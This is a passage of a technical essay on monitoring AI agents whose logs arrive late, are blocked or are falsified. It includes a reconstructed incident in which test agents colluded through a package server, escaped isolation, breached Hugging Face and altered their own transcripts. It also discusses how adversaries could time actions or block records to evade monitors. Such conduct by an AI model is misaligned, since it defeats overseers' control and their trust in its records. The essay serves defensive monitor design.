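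Yaakov Bar-Shalom published an exact update of this kind for the Kalman filter in 2002. It handles a late measurement whose timestamp falls between those of the last two, and it requires the correlation between the past state and the present one, which an ordinary filter doesn't keep. In 2004, Bar-Shalom and two colleagues published an approximate method for longer delays. It treats all the measurements since the late one's timestamp as a single equivalent measurement.

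With only a few hidden states, out-of-sequence updates save little compared with replay, so replay is better for most agent logs. Neither method can undo an alarm. In the two-state example, 63 minutes of silence bring the CUSUM statistic to its threshold of 8.4. If the agent took an ordinary action midway through the silence and the record arrives after the alarm, replay lowers the statistic to 7.1, but the monitor has already interrupted the agent.

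### Silence when records may be on their way

To avoid such false alarms, the monitor has to allow for delays before it treats silence as evidence. Let F(s) be the probability that a record arrives within a time s of the action. If an agent acts at a rate λ, the monitor should expect to have received

λ ∫ F(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t,

records of actions from the last t hours. Recent actions count for little in this integral, because their records have had little time to arrive. If the delays are independent and no such record has arrived, the silence is

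exp[(12 − 4) ∫ F(s) ds]

times as likely from an off-task agent as from an on-task one, provided the agent doesn't switch. The table assumes that the monitor had a complete log at the start of the silence.

| Length of silence | Ratio if records arrive at once | Ratio with exponential delays averaging 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 15 minutes | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 minutes | 55 | 15 |
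| 1 hour | 2,980 | 790 |

Delays weaken the evidence from a long silence as much as shortening it by 10 minutes would, and they remove most of the evidence from a short silence. With switching included, 15 minutes of silence raises a belief from 2% to 8%, compared with 18% if records arrive immediately.

If older records were still in transit when the silence began, their failure to arrive is also evidence, but mostly about what the agent was doing before the silence. A filter that attributes all of this evidence to the last 15 minutes is therefore overconfident about what the agent is doing now.

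Records are often sent together, so their delays aren't independent. If a single random delay, again averaging 10 minutes, applies to the whole log, the ratio after 15 minutes falls to 1.7. At the extreme, if a tool uploads its records only when a developer commits code, a lack of new records between commits is no evidence about the agent.

A designer can estimate F by comparing the times of actions with the arrival times of their records. The actions must be old enough for their records to have arrived. An estimate made at noon from that morning's actions leaves out the records that haven't arrived yet, which makes the delays look too short. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count the latest cases of a disease, because some doctors' reports come in late.

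### Clock errors, parallel calls and shared timestamps

An agent, its tools and the log server may run on different machines whose clocks disagree. Small errors have little effect on a belief about a slowly changing state. A clock error that adds a minute of apparent silence multiplies the odds that the agent in the example is off task by 1.14, and one that adds five minutes multiplies them by almost 2. But if one program logs local time and another logs UTC, the error can easily be an hour, which multiplies the odds by almost 3,000.

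Clock errors can also put a result before the call that produced it. The time gap is then negative, and the prediction formula can give impossible probabilities. For example, a gap of minus one hour turns a 2% belief into −10%. The monitor should take the order from sequence numbers where it can. It can also check timestamps against its own clock, since an action can't happen after its record arrives. If a machine's timestamps are consistently later than the arrival times, its clock is fast.

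Parallel tool calls also complicate the order of events. A model may request a test run and a file read in the same step, and the file read may finish first. The model chose both actions at the same time, so the choice is evidence about its state when it made the request. Each result should be dated to when it came back, because it could not have affected the agent earlier. The log needs an identifier that links each result to its call.

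Some loggers stamp every record in a batch with the upload time. Suppose an agent takes 12 actions in an hour, five minutes apart, and exactly one is flagged. A marks-only filter starts the hour with a belief of 3.2%. The belief at the end should be 6% if the flagged action came first and 29% if it came last. If all 12 records carry the same timestamp, the filter gives 10% either way, because it applies the whole hour's drift before processing any of them, so their order has no effect. When the order is known, spreading the records evenly over the hour can improve the estimate, though this works less well for agents that act in bursts. In either case, the monitor shouldn't count the time between uploads as silence.

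### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. Instead, they left each other messages on Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages, and used flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

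The technical report that OpenAI published in August allows a reconstruction of what its staff learned, and when. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What reached OpenAI staff | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The report describes none |
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
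| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory crashed, then signs that someone had gained administrator access | Staff rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
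| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

Late data can't explain the first three responses. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, responders knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. They gave this evidence too little weight, much as a filter would if its emission model treated such behaviour as normal. The information also did not spread within the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant.

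OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects to the word "could", because nobody should dismiss models that message each other or reach the internet. The 27 June alert supports that criticism, because the people who received it had investigated it and found the cause.

The delay in July was mainly in reviewing the logs. The agents' transcripts contained their plans, often explicitly, but no monitor flagged them in time. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Agents shared working Hugging Face credentials only 19 hours before they first extracted secrets from the company's servers, so the system would have had to react to something earlier, such as their internet access on 8 July. That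 is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim knowing what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Even a page might not have been enough, since an alert in June hadn't stopped the run.

The alert of 19 July came almost eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but it concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which was still going on. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine.

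Late information mattered more for connecting the two incidents, because each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Hugging Face also needed time to understand its logs. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face first tried two of Anthropic's models, which refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

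### Reconstructing the agents' own timeline

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts with the help of a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, which made it harder to establish when the agents had taken each action. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available.

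METR estimated the times of an agent's steps by finding moments when the agent had learned the real time, for example by running the "date" command, and spacing the steps in between evenly. To test this, METR hid about 139,000 of the known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours.

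The test makes interpolation look somewhat more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually had close neighbours. METR warns that errors could reach hours where known times are sparse or near the ends of a transcript. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates for the ten it had interpolated were accurate to within a few minutes. Errors of a few minutes would hardly matter for a state that changes over hours, but they could reverse the order of two actions in quick succession.

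Even a correct timestamp for a tool call may not show when the call took effect. METR traced one message to a background process that an agent had set up many hours earlier and that posted whenever a certain command ran. A monitor that gave the message the tool call's timestamp would date it far too early.

The investigators' evidence also arrived in batches. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI later estimated that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied a nearly complete set. METR revised its report substantially each time. In the first versions, for example, it had mistaken the name of a leading agent for a phase of a project. But METR didn't rerun every earlier analysis on the full set, so some of its findings still rest on partial data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging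 Face also revised its account, correcting how long the attack had lasted.

### How soon companies review agent activity

AI companies already monitor their internal agents, mostly after the agents have acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this offline monitoring. A model reads transcripts of the agents' actions, and people review whatever it flags.

OpenAI has a system that reviews each interaction with its internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. An action early in a session can wait much longer for review. If an agent goes off task at the start of a six-hour session, the review may come six and a half hours later, when evidence about the agent's state at the start has lost 96% of its relevance to the present. Developers leave some sessions open for days. Reviewing sessions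 at fixed intervals while they are still running would limit the wait.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has set itself shorter deadlines. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If an alert pages the safety, security and research teams, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, these targets allow an hour from detection to pause, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. They don't cover the time a monitor takes to detect the activity, and OpenAI hasn't said in its report how often it meets them.

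The available figures for Anthropic measure the volume of monitoring rather than its speed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes a two-stage system that surfaces about 50 agent transcripts a week for researchers to read and that didn't cover all agent use at the time. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

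If no one monitors an agent while it acts, review can come much later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of old transcripts that flagged 9.2 million for closer inspection. The search did not uncover a January incident until August.

Companies publish less about how quickly their monitors work than about how accurate they are. GovAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic test offline monitors on artificial transcripts that contain a harmful action. These tests can show whether a monitor catches the action, but not how long a real transcript would go unreviewed.

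Checking an action before it runs removes the delay in reviewing it. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested from the Hugging Face incident. The agent has to wait for each check, so these checks are practical only for a small share of its actions, and offline monitoring has to cover the rest.

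## Observation times chosen by an adversary

In the cases covered so far, records went missing or arrived late by accident, or as a side effect of what the agent was doing. An adversary would influence the timing of observations on purpose. The adversary could be an agent with a harmful goal, an outsider who has planted instructions for the agent, or someone who attacks the network between the agent and the monitor.

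### What an adversary can influence

Every agent has some influence over when it acts. It needs access to the logger or the network to influence which records reach the monitor, and access to a clock or the program that writes the log to influence timestamps. Each kind of influence needs its own defence. For example, moving the logger to another machine protects the records, but the agent still chooses when to act.

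False timestamps change the time gaps the filter uses. In the earlier example of a late record, a flagged action at 14:00 gave a 56% belief that the agent was off task, and the same flag dated 13:00 gave 34%. The true time must lie between the request that led to the action and the arrival of its record. The monitor can compute the belief for a range of times within these limits and act on the highest value.

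### Why average-case guarantees fail

The detection delays given earlier are averages that depend on how an off-task agent behaves. In the two-state example, CUSUM with timing takes about 1.6 hours to detect an agent that slows from 12 actions an hour to 4. If the off-task agent instead keeps up its usual 12 actions an hour, with 20% of them flagged, the unflagged actions cancel out the evidence from silence. The statistic then falls by an average of 1.6 nats per hour instead of rising by 4.8, and the average delay grows to about seven and a half hours.

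A CUSUM that uses only the marks would detect the same agent in about 1.9 hours, because each action is another chance of a flag. Using timing evidence therefore speeds up detection of an agent that slows down but delays detection of one that doesn't. The designer can run both versions, each with a threshold that allows one false alarm per 2,000 hours. Together they still raise about one false alarm per 1,000 hours, and they detect the slower agent within about 1.7 hours and the faster one within about 2.1 hours.

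Guarantees about lost records fail for a similar reason. If a fifth of an off-task agent's records go missing at random, the monitor takes only a little longer to detect the agent. If the missing fifth includes all the flagged records, the remaining marks make the agent look on-task. A guarantee that depends only on the loss rate can't cover both cases.

### Which blocking pattern does the most harm

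Control engineers have studied adversaries who can block a limited number of a sensor's messages. In *Stochastic Game in Remote Estimation under DoS Attacks* (2017), each message contains the sensor's best estimate of the hidden state. When a message arrives, the receiver's error drops to its lowest level. While messages are blocked, the receiver predicts the state from the last one it received, so its error depends only on how long ago that message arrived.

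If the error grows with each consecutive loss, an adversary who can block a fixed number of messages does the most total harm by blocking them in one unbroken run. Each loss in a run adds more error than the one before it, so joining two separate runs into one always increases the total.

In the two-state example, suppose the monitor is sent an exact report of the agent's state every ten minutes. After j reports in a row are lost, the monitor's expected squared error is 0.16(1 − e^(−j/6)). Twelve losses in a row produce about four times as much total error as twelve isolated losses. For a hidden number that grows by a factor of 1.2 between reports, the run of twelve adds about 46 times as much error variance as the isolated losses. The ratio is smaller in the two-state example because the error there is bounded.

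Blocking many reports in a row does the most harm, but it is also the easiest pattern to notice. If a tenth of reports are lost at random, the chance that any given twelve in a row all go missing is about one in a trillion. A monitor that raises an alarm after a few consecutive losses therefore forces an adversary to spread the blocking out, which does less harm.

An ordinary log record describes only one action, so a later record doesn't replace earlier ones that were blocked. If the logger keeps each record until the monitor confirms receipt, and resends any unconfirmed records after an interruption, blocking only delays the evidence.

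### Limits on how long and how often

In *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, De Persis and Tesi (2013) study a controller that keeps an unstable physical process steady over a network. Because an adversary's pattern may be unknown, they assume only that the total time blocked by time t is at most κ + t/τ, where κ is a fixed allowance and 1/τ is the maximum long-run share of time blocked. They reject random-loss models for this purpose because these leave out the attacker's intelligence.

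Let λ be the rate at which the process settles while the controller can reach it, and ρ the rate at which it can diverge during a block, adjusted upwards for some constants in the proof. If the controller updates often enough, the process remains stable as long as the blocked share is below approximately

λ / (λ + ρ).

With λ = 1 and ρ = 3 per hour, the controller can keep the process stable in the long run even if blocking takes up almost a quarter of the time, in any pattern that respects the limit. But with an allowance κ of one hour, the bound on the process is about 55 times as high as with no allowance, so the theorem permits a very large temporary error.

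The proof assumes the controller regains contact as soon as a block ends. In practice, some time passes before the next successful message, so many short blocks can do more harm than their total length suggests. De Persis and Tesi's 2015 version, restated in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017), therefore also limits how often blocks can begin.

These theorems concern the control of a physical process and don't directly bound a belief about an AI agent. But an operator can borrow the approach and enforce the limit with software that pauses the agent when the logger's heartbeats have been missing for more than the allowed time. The agent stays paused until contact returns, so an adversary who blocks the log for that long also stops the agent's work.

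### A worst-case bound on the belief

A monitor that polls the agent can also calculate the probability it should assign to the agent being off task under the least favourable pattern of blocking. Suppose 10% of an on-task agent's replies get lost at random, and nobody knows which replies an adversary would block while the agent is off task. If a reply is missing, the least favourable assumption is that the adversary was certain to block it, which makes the loss ten times as likely for an off-task agent as for an on-task one. If a reply arrives, the least favourable assumption is that the adversary was certain to let it through. An unflagged reply then divides the odds that the agent is off task by only 1.1.

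If the belief starts at 2%, one missing reply raises the upper bound to 17%, and it takes 24 unflagged replies to bring the bound back down. If the flag rates are right and the agent doesn't switch states in the meantime, the true probability can't exceed this bound, whatever the adversary blocks.

But the bound isn't much use at this loss rate. Even while the agent is on task, ordinary losses raise the bound faster than unflagged replies lower it, so it eventually approaches 100%. In this example, the bound falls on average only if ordinary losses are below about 3.4%. A more reliable logger therefore loses less evidence and also makes each remaining loss more suspicious.

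### Checks at unpredictable times

An operator who can't watch an agent continuously has to decide when to check it. Suppose the agent goes off task for 30 minutes, any check during that time would detect it, and the operator can make an average of one check an hour.

| Schedule | Episodes missed, at worst | Missed if the episode starts just after a check |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour at a known time | 100% | 100% |
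| One random moment in each clock hour | 56% | 88% |
| Poisson process | 61% | 61% |

With Poisson checks, the expected number of checks in 30 minutes is 0.5, so the chance of none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. With one random check in each clock hour, the check has a 50% chance of missing an episode that falls within a single hour. The worst case is an episode split evenly between two hours. Each hour's check has a 75% chance of missing it, so the chance that both miss it is 56%.

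Checking at one random moment in each hour looks slightly better until the agent can tell when a check has taken place. The agent can then infer that no other check will come before the next hour begins. Poisson checks are memoryless, so the time of the last check doesn't help the agent predict the next one. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) builds this property into a schedule for a team of inspectors by rejecting any plan in which the gaps between visits don't look exponentially distributed.

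A fixed quota of checks has a similar weakness. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) defines a sequential inspection game as one in which an inspector spreads a given number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count them. Once the quota is used up, the remaining periods are unguarded. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a version in which the inspected party may commit several violations. The inspector's best strategy is random and depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so the inspector can follow it without knowing whether an earlier violation succeeded, which is normally the case.

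Poisson checks leave some long gaps, which lose information. With an average of one check an hour, 14% of gaps last more than two hours. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, weigh this loss against the incentive to behave well between inspections. In their model of a firm that cares about its reputation, regular reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants information, and inspections at a constant random rate are best if it mainly wants to motivate the firm. If both matter, the best policy is to leave the firm alone for a fixed time after each inspection, then either inspect at once or inspect at a constant random rate.

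There is good evidence that people respond to predictable inspections. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) studies nursing homes in the United States, where inspectors come unannounced but roughly once a year. The risk of another inspection is close to zero at first and rises sharply after about 35 weeks. While the risk is low, nursing homes put in less effort and their patients are more likely to die. In a model fitted to these data, making the timing unpredictable saves as many additional lives as 10% more inspections, but leaves regulators with 2.7% less information about quality in an average week.

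An AI agent may not respond to the threat of inspection as a nursing home does, so the gain in effort may not carry over. The miss rates in the table depend only on when the episode happens, not on the agent's motives. Randomising the times adds little work, but it can't make up for too few checks. Poisson checks must average six an hour to detect 95% of 30-minute episodes.

### Records outside the agent's reach

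A monitor can make good use of timing only if the log is genuine. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The best protection is to have a separate program write the log. If every tool call passes through a gateway that the agent can't modify, the gateway can record the call and the time before forwarding it, then send the record to a server that the agent has no credentials for. The server can also link its entries in a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so anyone who has kept a recent fingerprint elsewhere can detect the change. The chain protects an entry only after it is written, so it doesn't reveal entries that were false from the start.

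Detecting false entries requires an independent log, such as a tool's own record of the commands it ran. Comparing the two logs in both directions reveals actions missing from the agent's log, as well as actions that appear only there and may never have happened. Checking a sample works well only when falsification is widespread. An operator who checks a random 5% of entries has a 5% chance of missing every false entry if there are 60, but a 77% chance if there are five. An automated comparison of every entry avoids this problem, although ordinary data loss will also cause mismatches that someone has to explain.

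Provan and Zhu (2026), in *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks*, work out how often to make such comparisons when an attacker falsifies the time. They study a generator that is disconnected from the power grid and must stay in step with it to reconnect safely. Devices on each side measure the electrical phase using clocks set by satellite signals, and an attacker can slowly shift those clocks with false signals. If the clocks disagree by 0.56 milliseconds, the generator is 10 degrees out of phase when it appears perfectly synchronised. Operators periodically audit the clocks against an independent time source.

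The paper measures evidence, in nats, by how much an attack changes the distribution of the operator's data. Provan and Zhu prove that this amount equals how unusual a combination of ordinary disturbances would have to be, at minimum, to produce the same data. For instance, a slightly slow clock might look like a slight change in the grid's frequency. An extra monitor helps to the extent that it makes such innocent explanations of the data less plausible.

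They then look for audit intervals short enough that every successful attack within their model leaves at least 4.8 nats of evidence. That is enough for a test designed for that attack to detect it half the time, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. In their case study, the intervals could be 1.1 to 8.4 times as long when the evidence from all monitors was combined as when each monitor was checked separately. They leave open how to build one test that works against every attack.

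The same reasoning applies to an agent's silences. A slow tool is often the simplest innocent explanation for a silence, but if the tool's own log shows that it returned after two seconds, the silence becomes much stronger evidence. An independent log can therefore be valuable even if it never reveals a false entry.

### Guarantees that end when testing ends

An operator might test an agent until the evidence shows that its failure rate is low, and then deploy it without further checks. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) shows that if an adversary does nothing until the test is over, no test can distinguish the system from one that isn't under attack, even if the test adapts to earlier results or contains secret random choices. The adversary can be an outsider who alters what the agent's tools return, so the agent itself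 doesn't have to be deceptive.

Suppose the test passes an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ and then allows H unchecked tasks. Let v be the failure rate under attack and p the rate without one. Singh proves that an adversary who learns of the pass and keeps its access can cause an expected number of additional failures of at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ).

If a system faces 1,000 tasks, fails 50% of them under attack and none otherwise, and a sound system has a 95% chance of passing the test, the expected number of failures is 475. A stricter test doesn't reduce this number unless it also fails more sound systems. The e-processes described earlier remain valid, but their guarantee covers only the test period.

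In an experiment with simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, Singh continued 48 tested runs both with and without an attack. The continuations with an attack broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks, while those without one broke no rule in the 191 tasks that could be scored.

Singh analyses a monitor that runs after deployment, combines likelihood ratios for many possible failure rates, and stops the agent permanently when the total reaches a threshold. The number of failures above a chosen reference rate then grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of tasks, even if the adversary can see the monitor's statistic. With a reference rate of 16.8% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the bound is about 22 excess failures in 100 tasks and 260 in 10,000. The theorem requires trustworthy records of outcomes, kept in logs that the adversary can't alter. It also counts every failure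 equally, so it doesn't rule out an irreversible failure before the alarm.

In live tests with 24 planned tasks each, the monitor reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per run and raised no false alarms in 48 runs without attacks. It also stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs, which halved the number of tasks the agents carried out. Violations per completed task therefore fell less than total violations, from 50% to about 31%.

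### Do agents time their actions?

This effort may be unnecessary if agents don't deliberately time their actions. Many of the failures researchers have documented are ordinary mistakes, such as typing into the wrong box. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often wrote their plans openly in their transcripts. Singh also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, which found that a model may say it knows it is being evaluated without changing what it does.

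Singh's experiments suggest that language models can time their actions if someone gives them a reason to. Before each task, a language model that controlled attacks received only an unreliable hint about whether testing was still under way. The model put the probability that testing was over at 7% during testing and 74% afterwards. When Singh replaced the hints with coin flips, the figures were 14% and 49%. With real hints, the model committed 2.1 violations per run after testing ended, compared with 1.4 with coin flips, but the difference was no longer clear when Singh counted all unscored outcomes against it.

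These models had received an adversarial objective, so the results show ability rather than inclination. The models were also inconsistent. Some miscounted earlier results or forgot that the test had already ended, and one refused to take part. METR's finding comes closer to showing inclination, because the agents interfered with their records without being told to. But falsifying a record is different from waiting for the right moment to act. None of this evidence shows a deployed agent deciding on its own to time its actions to avoid a monitor.

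The uncertainty matters less for precautions that interrupt little legitimate work. Random check times, logs outside the agent's reach and a second CUSUM that ignores timing are worth having even if agents never act strategically, because outsiders who attack the agents may do so. Worst-case bounds and permanent stops interrupt much more work, so they make sense where one successful episode could do serious damage, such as when an agent has access to credentials or production systems.
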